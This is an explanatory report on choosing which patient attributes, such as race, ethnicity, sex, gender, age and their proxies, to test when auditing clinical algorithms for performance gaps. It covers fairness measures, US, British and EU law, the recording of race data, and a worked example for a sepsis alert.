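# Which Sensitive Attributes to Audit in Clinical Algorithms: Race, Ethnicity, Sex, Gender, Age and the Problem of Proxies

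## What it means to test a clinical algorithm by patient group

A clinical algorithm is any rule, score or model that turns patient data into a risk, a diagnosis or a recommendation used in care. It may be a points chart that a nurse adds up by hand, a neural network that reads chest X-rays, or a language model that answers questions about a patient's symptoms. *Impact of Healthcare Algorithms on Racial and Ethnic Disparities* (Tipton, Leas and Flores, 2023), a review for the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, lists six broad purposes: screening, risk prediction, diagnosis, prognosis, treatment planning and the allocation of resources.

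An algorithm can work well for most patients and still fail a particular group. An audit is a planned test of whether an algorithm performs differently, or does more harm, in some patient groups. A sensitive attribute is a patient characteristic, such as race, sex or age, that the auditor uses to form these groups and compare results. It is also a protected characteristic where a law forbids discrimination based on it. Auditors have to choose the attributes first, because they can find a gap between two groups only if someone has recorded which patients belong to each group and decided to compare them.

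Groups and measures need to be chosen in advance, because an analyst who checks enough of them will find a gap by chance. Few published evaluations do this. *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine* (2026), a systematic review, found one study that reported performance separately for groups chosen in advance, and none that had set a minimum acceptable performance for each group in advance. *Reporting of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (Rountree, Lin and colleagues, 2025) examined 45 highly cited papers on predicting cardiovascular disease or severe COVID-19. None evaluated a fairness metric, a measure of how much a model's results differ between groups, although simple comparisons of performance by sex or race were somewhat common.

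*KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026), a study of audit methods on synthetic patients, gives three reasons why an audit may find no gap between patient groups: no gap exists, the analyst examined the wrong variables, or the group was too small for the test to detect a gap. The output looks identical in each case, so a finding of no gap also needs careful interpretation.

### Four measures, and what an average can hide

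Suppose an algorithm flags every patient whose predicted risk of some disease passes a cut-off. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the algorithm flags. The false positive rate is the share of patients without the disease whom it flags. Many papers instead report specificity, which is one minus the false positive rate. The table uses invented numbers to show sensitivity and the false positive rate for 10,000 patients in two groups.

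| Invented example | Group A | Group B | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| With the disease | 900 | 200 | 1,100 |
| With the disease and flagged | 765 | 100 | 865 |
| Without the disease | 8,100 | 800 | 8,900 |
| Without the disease but flagged | 810 | 40 | 850 |
| Sensitivity | 765 / 900 = 85% | 100 / 200 = 50% | 865 / 1,100 = 79% |
| False positive rate | 810 / 8,100 = 10% | 40 / 800 = 5% | 850 / 8,900 = 10% |

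The overall sensitivity of 79% is close to group A's figure because group A has 900 of the 1,100 sick patients. In group B, the algorithm misses half of the cases. Accuracy, the share of all patients whom the algorithm sorts correctly, is an even poorer guide here. It is 89.5% in group A and 86% in group B, because healthy patients outnumber sick ones and group B's fewer false alarms offset most of its missed cases.

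Both rates depend on the cut-off. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, illustrate the choice with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Performing extensive surgery on every woman with a predicted risk of 10% or more means accepting up to nine such operations on benign tumours for each one on a malignant tumour. Clinicians from different countries favoured cut-offs from 5% to 40%. An audit of sensitivity therefore has to use the cut-off that clinicians will apply in practice.

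Calibration and AUC can be measured without choosing a cut-off. Calibration is how closely predicted risks match the rates at which the outcome occurs. Among patients with a predicted risk of 20%, about one in five should have the outcome. AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, also written AUROC) is the probability that a random patient with the outcome scores higher than a random patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect ranking.

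AUC depends only on how patients are ranked, so it can stay high even when the predicted risks are badly wrong. Van Calster and colleagues note that dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave its AUC unchanged, even though no woman would then reach the threshold for extensive surgery. Likewise, halving the predicted risk of everyone in group B would leave that group's AUC unchanged but move many of its patients below the cut-off. For this reason, *Critical Appraisal of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Predictive AI* (Matos, Van Calster and colleagues, 2025) recommends comparing AUC between groups only alongside a measure of calibration.

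In *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements*, a 2026 study of deaths within 30 days using intensive care data, AUC varied only from 0.88 to 0.91 across racial groups. However, calibration was off by 0.024 among Black patients and by 0.030, in the opposite direction, among patients recorded as "Other or Unknown". The study marked both groups for recalibration before any use of the model. These estimates were exploratory and not corrected for multiple comparisons. A higher AUC also does not prove that a model serves a group better. *Paradoxical inflation of prediction model performance measures in minority patient subgroups* (2026) reports a model of opioid use with an AUC of 0.93 in Black patients and 0.86 in White patients, and treats the higher figure as inflated, partly by upstream bias.

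Average calibration can hide errors because those in opposite directions cancel. *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (Modenesi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) audited two chest X-ray classifiers that showed no detectable error overall. The classifiers over-predicted in some sets of similar cases and under-predicted in others, and these errors offset each other.

The choice of measure can change what an audit finds. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) trained another chest X-ray model to detect an enlarged heart and tested it on 22,281 images. The AUC was 0.85 for White patients and 0.86 for Black patients, so an auditor who compared only AUCs would report no gap. But sensitivity was 0.43 for White patients and 0.60 for Black patients, and the false positive rates were 6% and 11%, respectively.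 The model flagged images from Black patients more often, whether or not the heart was enlarged. Which group fares worse depends on whether a missed enlargement or a false alarm does more harm.

Bissoto and colleagues also used a clustering method to sort the same images into 15 groups without demographic labels. Sensitivity in those groups ranged from 0.10 to 0.98. Part of that spread arises because the method used the model's own predictions to form the clusters, so a cluster of flagged images will have high sensitivity almost by definition. Still, the clusters corresponded more closely to the angle of the X-ray and the presence of tubes and other devices than to race or sex, and an audit by sensitive attribute alone would have missed much of this variation.

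### Why the measures conflict

If a developer repaired the algorithm in the invented table so that group B also had a sensitivity of 85% and a false positive rate of 10%, it would flag 170 sick and 80 healthy patients in group B. Of the flagged patients, 68% would have the disease in group B, against 49% in group A. When a disease is more common in one group and both groups have the same sensitivity and false positive rate, flagged patients in that group are more likely to have the disease. Flagged patients can have the same risk in both groups only if sensitivity or the false positive rate differs between them.

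In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) considered three fairness conditions for risk scores: calibration within each group, the same average score for sick patients in both groups, and the same average score for healthy patients in both groups. They proved that a score can meet all three only if the groups have equal disease rates or the model predicts perfectly. Even meeting the conditions approximately requires nearly equal disease rates or nearly perfect predictions.

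The theorem concerns a single output, but people sometimes apply it too broadly. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) points out that a calibrated score and the yes-or-no flags derived from it are two separate outputs, and that the score can sometimes be calibrated while the flags have equal error rates. More often, an auditor has to decide which measure to prioritize. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) ties that decision to how the score is used, since missed cases may matter most for a screening test that triggers a second look, whereas a physician who applies one threshold to everybody needs calibration.

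### What race, ethnicity, sex and gender measure

Research papers often merge race and ethnicity into one variable, and readers then interpret differences between the resulting groups as biological. Rountree and colleagues distinguish the two. Race is a social category based on perceived physical differences, and in a model it often stands for the social and health consequences of racism. Ethnicity refers to shared culture, language, geography, religion and history. Neither contains biological information, unlike genetic ancestry, which describes genetic similarity between people with common ancestors and requires DNA to measure.

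Recorded race is a poor substitute for that measurement. Tipton and colleagues note that genetic variation is typically greater within a racial or ethnic group than between groups. The National Academies' *Rethinking Race and Ethnicity in Biomedical Research* (2025) concludes that the US government's categories are not useful proxies for biology, and the federal directive that sets out those categories calls them sociopolitical constructs.

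Skin tone is a physical property that varies widely among people of the same recorded race. It matters for devices that use light, such as the pulse oximeter, a fingertip clip that estimates blood oxygen. In January 2025, the FDA, the US regulator of drugs and medical devices, proposed in draft recommendations that manufacturers assess skin tone in two ways. An observer matches the skin to a shade on the Monk Skin Tone Scale, and an instrument measures skin colour to calculate a number called the individual typology angle.

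An auditor should choose the attribute based on the suspected cause of a performance gap. If pigment distorts a sensor's readings, the error will follow skin tone, and comparing patients by race will partly obscure it. If a group has less complete records because it has had less access to specialists, race or ethnicity is the relevant attribute, and measuring skin colour would reveal little.

Sex and gender also need to be separated. Sex refers to the biological factors used to categorise people as male, female or intersex, while gender refers to how a person presents in society, as influenced by culture and psychology. Rountree and colleagues warn that a variable for one often captures some of the effect of the other. If a model misses more heart attacks in patients recorded as female, a single M or F field cannot show whether the cause is biological, such as a different normal range for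 a blood test, or lies in how clinicians respond to women who report chest pain.

### Four senses of "proxy"

Writers on clinical algorithms use the word "proxy" for at least four different things.

- A proxy input is a variable given to the model that carries information about a sensitive attribute. A medical image can be one, since models can infer a patient's race from it, as Gao, Chou and colleagues (2024), in *What is Fair?*, report.
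- A proxy outcome is a measurable quantity that the model predicts in place of what matters, such as the cost of a patient's care in place of the need for it.
- An inferred attribute is an estimate of a patient's race or other attribute, made because nobody recorded the true value. An example is a probability of being Hispanic, calculated from surname and address.
- Race used in place of another measure is recorded race entered into a formula as a substitute for something in the body or in a person's circumstances. Older equations for kidney function, for example, adjusted the result if the patient was Black.

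Proxy inputs and inferred attributes both rely on a statistical link between a patient attribute and other data. An address that helps an auditor estimate ethnicity can also make a model's predictions differ by ethnicity. The auditor estimates ethnicity deliberately, to look for a gap between groups, while a developer may have included the address without considering ethnicity. Race can itself be a proxy when a model uses it in place of another measure.

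### Using an attribute to predict and using it to test

A race-aware model takes recorded race as an input, so changing a patient's recorded race can change their predicted risk. A race-free model doesn't use race as an input, but an auditor can test either kind by race. The auditor runs the model unchanged, matches each prediction to the patient's recorded race and eventual outcome, and calculates the measures for each group. This use of race doesn't change anyone's prediction or care, even when the model itself takes race as an input.

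Modenesi and colleagues keep the two uses separate. Their method sorts patients into sets that are alike in the features that predict the outcome, without using race. The analyst then uses recorded race to compare the average prediction error of two groups within each set. Overall error may differ between the groups because one has more of the kinds of patient for whom the model errs regardless of race, or because the model errs differently for patients of different races who are otherwise alike. A single average for each group cannot distinguish these situations, but the comparison within sets can. Improving predictions for the kinds of patient the model gets wrong regardless of race would address the first situation, but not necessarily the second.

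Whether a model should use race as an input has long been disputed, but a model that excludes race still needs to be tested by race. In the proof by Kleinberg and colleagues, fairness conditions conflict even though the rule that assigns scores has no access to a person's group. Gao and colleagues point out that deleting an attribute may not help, because other variables correlate with it and the quality of the remaining data can differ between groups. For example, family history is an important predictor of cancer, but it is less reliably documented for Black participants in self-reported data. A model that relies on family history may therefore work less well for them even if it excludes race, and testing for this requires knowing which patients are Black.

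The public record often lacks information about patient groups. Bissoto and colleagues cite a review of FDA-approved AI medical devices which found that information on race or ethnicity was available for fewer than 4% of devices, and information on age subgroups for fewer than 19%.

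## Drawing up the list of attributes to test

An auditor could compare patients by hundreds of characteristics. The list has to be short enough to test properly, yet include the groups that the algorithm is most likely to fail. An auditor can build one in six steps:

1. Start with the characteristics on which the law forbids discrimination.
2. Add attributes linked to known differences in how often people get the disease, how it appears or how clinicians treat it.
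3. Write down how this particular algorithm could fail each group, and add any other attribute for which such a failure is plausible.
4. Check which groups the hospital or clinic serves, and in what numbers.
5. Check which attributes the records contain, and for how many patients.
6. Show the draft to patients and to the staff who will use the algorithm, and revise it.

Data come fifth because an auditor who starts with the columns in a database will never consider an attribute that nobody recorded. The patients whose attributes staff record least completely may also be those about whom an algorithm has the least information. Auditors should use the available data to decide how and when to test an attribute, but not whether it belongs on the list.

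### The legal minimum in the United States

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 US health insurance law, prohibits discrimination based on race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money, which make up most of American healthcare. The law firm Manatt, in *HHS Finalizes Antidiscrimination Rules On Patient Care Decision Tools, Including AI*, lists hospitals, physicians' practices, nursing homes, health insurers and state Medicaid agencies among the organisations the section binds.

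The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) applied the ban to algorithms in the regulation *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs and Activities* (2024). Its section 45 CFR 92.210 covers "patient care decision support tools", which the draft had called "clinical algorithms". The term includes non-automated tools, such as a paper scoring chart, as well as neural networks.

Section 92.210 prohibits organisations from discriminating through their use of these tools. They also have continuing duties to make reasonable efforts to identify the tools they use whose inputs measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability, and to make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from each tool they identify. These duties fall on the users of a tool, such as hospitals and insurers, as Fierce Healthcare reported when HHS issued the rule.

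The duty to identify tools is narrower than an audit because it depends on the tools' inputs. A hospital checking inputs would find a kidney equation that adjusts for race. It could overlook a model that excludes race but misses more cases among Black patients, although the general prohibition applies to both. Section 92.210 also sets no performance measure, minimum group size or acceptable gap. An auditor can start with the six legal grounds but has to decide the rest.

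In October 2025, a federal court in Mississippi voided certain provisions of the 2024 regulation in *Tennessee v. Kennedy*, to the extent that they extended the ban on sex discrimination to gender identity. HHS listed these provisions in its *Notice of Vacatur Regarding Certain Provisions* (2026), published that June, and confirmed that the others remain in force. Section 92.210 is not on the list, so hospitals still have to examine their tools, and sex is still one of the grounds. HHS will not enforce the voided protections for gender identity, but an auditor may still test by gender identity where there is a clinical reason.

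In a press release of July 23, 2026, HHS announced the end of disparate-impact liability under its Title VI regulations. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans discrimination by race, colour or national origin in federally funded programmes. Disparate impact occurs when a practice applies the same rule to everyone but harms one group more. Many of the gaps that an audit can find fit this definition. HHS argues that the statute forbids only intentional discrimination, and that the old provisions gave organisations an incentive to base decisions on race to avoid enforcement.

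LeadingAge (2026), an association of non-profit providers of services for older people, notes that HHS issued the rule without first inviting public comment. It adds that the Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that individuals could not sue for disparate impact under Title VI. Now that HHS has removed its own provisions, people with such claims have little recourse under that law.

The July rule is limited to Title VI and leaves section 92.210 in place. However, Section 1557 takes its racial grounds and some of its enforcement mechanisms from Title VI, so it is unclear how HHS would now respond to an algorithm that unintentionally works worse for one racial group. HHS says it will still consider statistical disparities, along with other evidence, when it assesses whether discrimination was intentional. A gap that a hospital measured and then ignored could be part of that evidence.

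A later HHS rule narrows disability protections for people with gender dysphoria, which is distress caused by a mismatch between a person's gender identity and their sex. The National Women's Law Center, an advocacy group that opposes the change, describes the rule in *NWLC on Trump-Vance Administration's Final HHS Rule Weakening Disability Nondiscrimination Protections* (2026). Section 1557 still prohibits discrimination based on disability.

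### The disclosures that hospitals are about to lose

A hospital usually depends on the company that sells a tool to learn which inputs it uses. Since January 2025, US rules have required certified health record software to disclose 31 "source attributes" for each predictive tool it supplies. These are facts about the tool, such as who paid for it, not sensitive attributes of patients. The *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) from HIMSS, a health technology association, explains that users had to be able to reach a plain-language description on the screen or through a link.

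Three of the 31 dealt directly with demographics:

- whether the tool used characteristics such as race, ethnicity, language, sex, gender identity, sexual orientation or date of birth as inputs, along with data on social circumstances and health status;
- how well the training data represented patients by those characteristics;
- how well the data for external validation, meaning a test on patients from elsewhere, represented them.

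Another six attributes dealt with fairness: the developer's approach to making the output fair, its approach to managing bias, fairness results in test, external and local data, and the plan for monitoring fairness after deployment. The rest covered topics such as the tool's purpose, known limits, accuracy and update schedule.

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), the part of HHS that runs the certification programme, has now withdrawn the requirement through its final rule *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), known as HTI-5. Nonalgorithmic's blog post *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) dates the removal to December 28, 2026. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that ONC also removed the requirements for developers to manage the risks of their predictive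 tools and to keep the disclosures up to date.

Nonalgorithmic summarises ONC's three reasons: clinicians rarely opened the disclosures while treating patients, the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and responsibility for algorithm safety lies with the FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule. HHS expects HTI-5 to save $1.55 billion. That estimate covers the whole rule, which removes 14 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and revises seven others, so it does not show what the disclosures alone cost. In *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification*, Landi (2026) reports that ONC scaled back its original proposal considerably but kept the removal of the disclosures.

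A large majority of commenters opposed this part of the proposal. Some argued that the disclosures were mainly for the hospital staff who buy tools, govern their use and check their safety. Nonalgorithmic adds that many decision-support tools fall outside the FDA's review of medical devices, which leaves the nondiscrimination rule as the only federal protection.

For audits, the objection is stronger than ONC's first reason, because a committee may have read a label before buying the tool even if doctors don't open it during a night shift. Section 92.210 still requires hospitals to identify tools that use certain inputs, but HTI-5 removes a standard way to find out which tools do. Hospitals can instead require the same information in their purchase contracts and with every update. Large hospitals will probably find this easier to negotiate than small clinics will.

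### Lists in Great Britain and the European Union

The Equality Act 2010, which applies in Great Britain, names nine protected characteristics: age, disability, gender reassignment, marriage and civil partnership, pregnancy and maternity, race, religion or belief, sex, and sexual orientation. In services to the public, including healthcare, the Act does not protect marriage and civil partnership, and it protects age only for adults.

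European law also restricts the use of the data an audit needs to group patients. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives extra protection to "special categories" of personal data, which include health and ethnic origin. The table compares the three sets of rules.

| Attribute | Section 1557 (US) | Equality Act 2010 (Great Britain) | Special category under the GDPR (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
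| Race, colour, ethnic or national origin | Race, colour and national origin | Yes, all under "race" | Racial or ethnic origin |
| Sex | Yes | Yes | No |
| Age | Yes | Yes, adults only for services | No |
| Disability | Yes | Yes | Yes, as health data |
| Pregnancy | Yes, under sex in the 2024 regulation | Yes | Yes, as health data |
| Sexual orientation | Yes, under sex in the 2024 regulation | Yes | Yes |
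| Gender identity or reassignment | Provisions cancelled in 2025 | Gender reassignment | Not by name |
| Religion or belief | No | Yes | Yes |

The British list is longer, and the Act also prohibits indirect discrimination. An organisation discriminates indirectly when it applies the same practice to everyone, the practice puts people with a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage, and the organisation cannot justify it as a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim. A hospital could therefore break the law by using an algorithm that works worse for one ethnic group, even if nobody intended the difference.

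Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk AI systems to examine their data for biases that could harm health or lead to unlawful discrimination, but it does not list the attributes to test. Article 10(5) allows them to use special-category data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The developer must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not suffice. It must also restrict access to the data, keep them from other organisations, record why it needed them, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends.

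A European developer can compare results by age and sex without the permission in Article 10(5), but often needs it to compare them by ethnicity or disability. The permission covers developers but not hospitals that only use a system. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed moving it to a new Article 4a and extending it to users of AI systems and to systems outside the high-risk class.

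### What the standards add

Voluntary standards for health AI generally leave the choice of attributes to the auditor. Under STANDING Together, a set of international recommendations on health datasets, people who use a dataset should identify in advance the groups at risk of worse performance or harm in their setting. This corresponds to the second and third steps above. The recommendations also state that people who compile datasets should document which groups the data include and which attributes are missing.

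PROBAST+AI, a 2025 tool for judging the quality of studies of prediction models, has sections on participants and data sources, predictors, outcomes and analysis. It helps a reviewer see whether a study's patients resemble those on whom a hospital would use the model. The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a US group of health systems and technology companies, publishes a template for describing a model, with space for fairness results and steps taken to reduce bias. A developer could fill in the fairness results after comparing only men and women, so an auditor should check which groups the developer compared.

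### Which attributes researchers test

*A scoping review and evidence gap analysis of clinical AI fairness* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2025) searched five databases and analysed 467 papers. Race or ethnicity featured in 55.9% of them, sex or gender in 51.6% and age in 30.2%. The review combined sex with gender, and race with ethnicity, because the papers often did not distinguish them. All of the papers were about fairness, so these percentages almost certainly overstate how often developers of clinical algorithms in general test for any of these attributes.

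Socioeconomic status came next, followed by skin tone, location, health condition, language, medical institution and education. Marital status, weight and height, lifestyle and the clinician's experience each appeared in at least three papers. Religion and sexual orientation each appeared in one. Liu and colleagues do not list disability, one of the six grounds in US law, as a category, although "health condition" may include some disabilities.

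Age is tested far less often than race and sex, which is surprising because most health records contain a date of birth and many diseases become more common with age. Researchers may regard age as an ordinary medical predictor and so forget to compare a model's performance across age groups. But including age as an input does not guarantee that a model works equally well for old and young patients.

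The choice of dataset explains part of the pattern. Two thirds of the papers used only public datasets, and a researcher can compare only the attributes that a dataset contains. Eight papers used a well-known public dataset on heart disease, and none examined any attribute other than age and sex. Papers using the MIMIC databases, which contain hospital records from intensive care, could also look at language, education, marital status and socioeconomic status.

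Researchers also chose attributes to suit the disease, often testing skin tone in studies of skin cancer, location in studies of infectious disease and medical institution in studies of cancer. Liu and colleagues also give the example of MELD, a score that helps determine who receives a liver transplant and uses blood creatinine as a sign of kidney function. Women typically have lower creatinine than men, but the score applied the same reference standard to both. It therefore tended to underestimate kidney problems in women and lowered their chance of a transplant. An auditor who knew that creatinine differs by sex could have put sex at the top of the list before seeing any results.

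The published papers also offer little help with the duty in section 92.210 to identify inputs. Only 62 of the 467 explicitly said whether a model used the sensitive attributes as predictors.

### Short lists and long lists

A short standard list, such as race or ethnicity, sex and age, lets hospitals compare results across tools and sites. It also prevents developers from quietly replacing an attribute that shows a gap with one that does not, and the groups are usually large. However, these three attributes will miss problems that arise from a particular disease, place or way of working.

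An audit in Scotland adapted its list of attributes to local circumstances. Scotland's health service uses a score called SPARRA to predict who is at risk of an emergency hospital admission. Researchers tested the score by age, sex and ethnicity, and also by deprivation and by whether people lived on an island or the mainland. Calibration was good across the groups, but the rates of missed cases and false alarms varied widely.

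Deprivation and island residence are not protected characteristics under the Equality Act, but both could plausibly affect the outcome the score predicts. Someone who lives a ferry journey from the nearest large hospital may be treated locally for an illness that would lead to an emergency admission in Glasgow. The outcome would then reflect distance as well as illness. An auditor in a compact city would have little reason to copy the island comparison, but might compare neighbourhoods that have good transport with those that have poor transport.

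Some useful groups are not demographic, such as the X-ray angles in the audit by Bissoto and colleagues. An attribute such as the ward, the scanner or the time of day may belong on the list if it changes the data an algorithm receives.

KAISEN, by Roy and colleagues, went further and used 15 attributes, but its patients were synthetic, which makes a long list much easier to manage. A researcher can give every synthetic patient a value for every attribute and generate more patients when a group is too small, whereas a hospital is limited to the patients it has treated and the details its staff recorded.

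Long lists also produce false alarms. Suppose an algorithm works equally well for everyone, and an auditor tests each attribute once with a 5% chance of wrongly declaring a gap. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in k tests is 1 − 0.95ᵏ, which is 26% for six tests and 54% for 15. Comparing four performance measures for each of 15 attributes takes 60 tests, which raises the chance to 95% and produces about three false alarms on average. The figures will differ in practice because real tests overlap. For example, older patients may be more likely to have a disability.

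The auditor can reduce false alarms by requiring stronger evidence from each test. Dividing the 5% limit by 15 gives a limit of 0.33% per test and keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at or below 5%. This also makes real gaps harder to detect, especially in small groups. In a group with 20 cases of a disease, one missed case lowers sensitivity by five percentage points.

A sensible approach is to divide the list into main and exploratory comparisons before looking at any results. The main comparisons cover the few attributes with a strong reason for testing, each with a chosen measure and a significance threshold adjusted for the number of tests. The auditor can explore other attributes and check any gaps in data from new patients. Small groups at risk of serious harm need a different method, such as asking clinicians to review every missed case. The auditor should also report the attributes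 that showed no gap, so that readers know how many comparisons were made.

There is a case for a longer exploratory list when a tool can cause serious harm, because a missed disparity can continue for years, whereas a false alarm usually takes up some staff time. This is a weak argument for adding more main comparisons, because each addition makes the others less likely to detect a real gap.

### A worked example: choosing attributes for a sepsis alert

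In this invented example, a US hospital wants to audit a sepsis alert. Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection, and early treatment can prevent death. Each hour, the alert estimates every adult inpatient's risk from temperature, heart rate, blood pressure, oxygen level, blood tests and nurses' notes on confusion. The hospital admits 40,000 adults a year, of whom 2,000 develop sepsis. All figures here and below are invented.

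The legal minimum is race, colour, national origin, sex, age and disability. Known disparities then help to rank these attributes. Sepsis is more common in older people, and US researchers have found higher rates among Black people than among White people, so age and race move towards the top.

The auditor next goes through the alert's inputs and asks how each could mislead it:

- Older patients can have a serious infection without a fever, so the alert may miss them.
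- Pulse oximeters can overestimate oxygen levels in patients with darker skin, which would make those patients look less ill.
- The alert treats high creatinine as a sign of organ damage. If it uses one cut-off for everybody, it could understate kidney damage in women, as MELD did.
- Nurses may find it harder to recognise new confusion in a patient with dementia or a learning disability, or in one who speaks a different language.
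- Heart rate and white blood cell count normally rise in pregnancy, which could trigger false alarms.
- Some patients with a weakened immune system cannot produce the rise in white blood cells that the alert looks for.
- Nurses on some wards measure vital signs every hour and on others every eight hours, so the alert may work with old readings.

This step adds language, pregnancy, immune status and ward to the list. Pregnancy also has a legal basis, because the 2024 regulation treats pregnancy discrimination as a form of sex discrimination. The other three are included because of how the alert works.

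Which attributes the hospital can test depends on its case numbers and its records. About 13% of patients prefer a language other than English, and 260 of them develop sepsis each year, compared with only 20 patients who are pregnant or have recently given birth. The records give age, sex and ward for everyone, preferred language for 97%, and race and ethnicity for 90%. Staff have recorded disability for only 30% of patients and have not recorded national origin or skin tone.

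The auditor then takes the draft to ward nurses, interpreters and a panel of former patients. The interpreters report that nurses often write "unable to assess" in the confusion field when no interpreter is available. The alert treats that entry as normal. It could therefore fail these patients in a specific way that is easy to check, so the auditor moves language above sex. Disability stays near the top despite the poor records because relatives of patients with learning disabilities say they noticed changes in behaviour hours before staff did.

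The final list ranks attributes by how strong the reason is to suspect a failure and how much harm that failure could do. The last column shows how the available data affect the plan.

| Rank | Attribute | Main reason | Sepsis cases a year in the smallest group | Plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Age: 18–64, 65–79, 80 and over | Infection without fever, and the highest number of cases in older patients | 600 | Main comparison |
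| 2 | Race and ethnicity | Legal ground, higher rates of sepsis in Black patients, possible oximeter error | 90 | Main comparison, after a check of the records |
| 3 | Disability | Legal ground, and staff may overlook new confusion | Unknown | Review missed cases now and start recording disability |
| 4 | Preferred language | Missing confusion notes that the alert treats as normal | 260 | Main comparison |
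| 5 | Sex | Legal ground, and a single creatinine cut-off | 900 | Main comparison |
| 6 | Immune status | White blood cells may not rise | 240 | Exploratory |
| 7 | Pregnancy or recent birth | Legal ground, and normal changes that resemble sepsis | 20 | Review every missed case and a sample of false alarms |
| 8 | Ward | Differences in how often nurses measure vital signs | 150 | Exploratory |

The hospital has four main comparisons and uses sensitivity as the measure for all of them, because a missed case of sepsis can be fatal. It runs one overall test for each attribute at a significance level of 1.25%, which keeps the chance of wrongly finding a difference in any of the four at or below 5%. It also reports false positive rates, because nurses who receive too many unnecessary alerts may start to ignore them.

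National origin and colour are legal grounds, but they have no rows of their own because the hospital lacks the data. Preferred language covers national origin only partly, as many people born abroad prefer English. To investigate colour, the hospital plans a separate study that measures skin tone and compares oximeter readings with oxygen levels in blood samples. The hospital leaves out religion and marital status because nobody could suggest how either would affect the alert. If the developer later adds an input, such as the number of previous hospital visits, the auditor will need to repeat the third step. Insurance status could then belong on the list, because patients without insurance may have fewer visits on record.

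## Checking how race and ethnicity were recorded

The hospital in the sepsis example had race and ethnicity entries for 90% of its patients, but some of those entries could be wrong. Before comparing results by race, an auditor needs to look for missing entries and for discordance, which is disagreement between two records of the same person's race or ethnicity.

### From the front desk to the dataset

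A patient's race and ethnicity are usually first recorded at registration, when a clerk asks for them or the patient picks them from a menu on a form or website. Parents usually answer for children.

Staff sometimes record a patient's race or ethnicity without asking. Tsalidis, Bharadwaj and Shen (2025), in *Standardization and accuracy of race and ethnicity data*, cite research in which clerks judged a patient's race from appearance or surname. Staff often find the question awkward, and so do some patients. In one study the paper cites, 28% of respondents were uncomfortable giving the information to a clerk. The dataset rarely shows whether a patient chose the category or a clerk guessed it.

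The list of options for race also matters. In *Error Rates in Race and Ethnicity Designation Across Large Pediatric Health Systems*, Freed, Bogan and colleagues (2024) found 6, 17 and 49 options at three health systems in Michigan. Field names can also be misleading. In *Accuracy of Race and Ethnicity Data in the Pediatric Electronic Health Record*, Cowden, Drake and colleagues (2025) describe a children's hospital in Kansas City where the "Ethnicity" field covered only Hispanic identity. A separate "Nationality" field was meant for ethnic background, but it was optional and staff sometimes skipped it.

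Software then converts and merges the codes. McAdam, Richard and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Accuracy of Administratively Recorded Race/Ethnicity in the Military Health System*, traced this process for US military personnel. Recruits complete a form that separates Asians from Pacific Islanders and lets them select more than one race. The data pass through an enrolment database to a research repository, where the commonly used race field combines Asians with Pacific Islanders and holds only one race per person. Of the people who described themselves as both White and Black in a questionnaire, the repository listed 41% as Black, 32% as "other" and 15% as White.

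Pooling data from several hospitals adds another conversion. Tsalidis and colleagues worked on a project that combines records of more than 100,000 critically ill patients. Some of its hospitals divided ethnicity into over 100 subcategories. Some offered a "multiracial" option, while others let patients tick every race that applied. The same patient could therefore be put in different groups depending on the hospital.

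### US federal categories and NHS codes

Most American menus of race and ethnicity options derive from Statistical Policy Directive No. 15, a standard set by the White House's Office of Management and Budget. The Congressional Research Service's *Revisions to Statistical Policy Directive No. 15* (2026) explains that the directive is meant to keep race and ethnicity data comparable across federal datasets. Hospitals can offer more detailed options, as long as these can be grouped into the federal categories for reports to federal programmes. The Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, requires them to collect race and ethnicity data but only encourages them to use the federal categories, according to *Knowledge Architecture for Race and Ethnic Group Defining in Learning Health Systems* (Hudson, van Staden and colleagues, 2026).

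The table compares the minimum US categories with the codes that English hospitals have long used in National Health Service (NHS) data.

| System | Question | Categories | More than one answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, 1977 | Race and Hispanic origin, asked separately or together | American Indian or Alaskan Native; Asian or Pacific Islander; Black; White; Hispanic | No |
| US, 1997 | Usually two questions, one on Hispanic ethnicity and one on race | As in 1977, but with Asian separate from Native Hawaiian or Other Pacific Islander | Yes, for race |
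| US, 2024 | One question on race and ethnicity | As in 1997, plus Middle Eastern or North African | Yes |
| NHS in England | One question on ethnic category | 16 categories from the 2001 census, such as Indian, Pakistani, Caribbean and White Irish | No, but mixed backgrounds have their own codes |

The Office of Management and Budget's *Revisions to OMB's Statistical Policy Directive No. 15* (2024) changed who belongs to which group. Under the 1997 standard, for example, a patient of Lebanese descent counted as White. The two-question format also suited many Hispanic patients poorly, because they had to choose a race as well as an ethnicity. In the military questionnaire, which used that format, more than half of the people who chose "other" as their race gave descriptions that suggested they were Hispanic, such as "Mexican" or "Puerto Rican."

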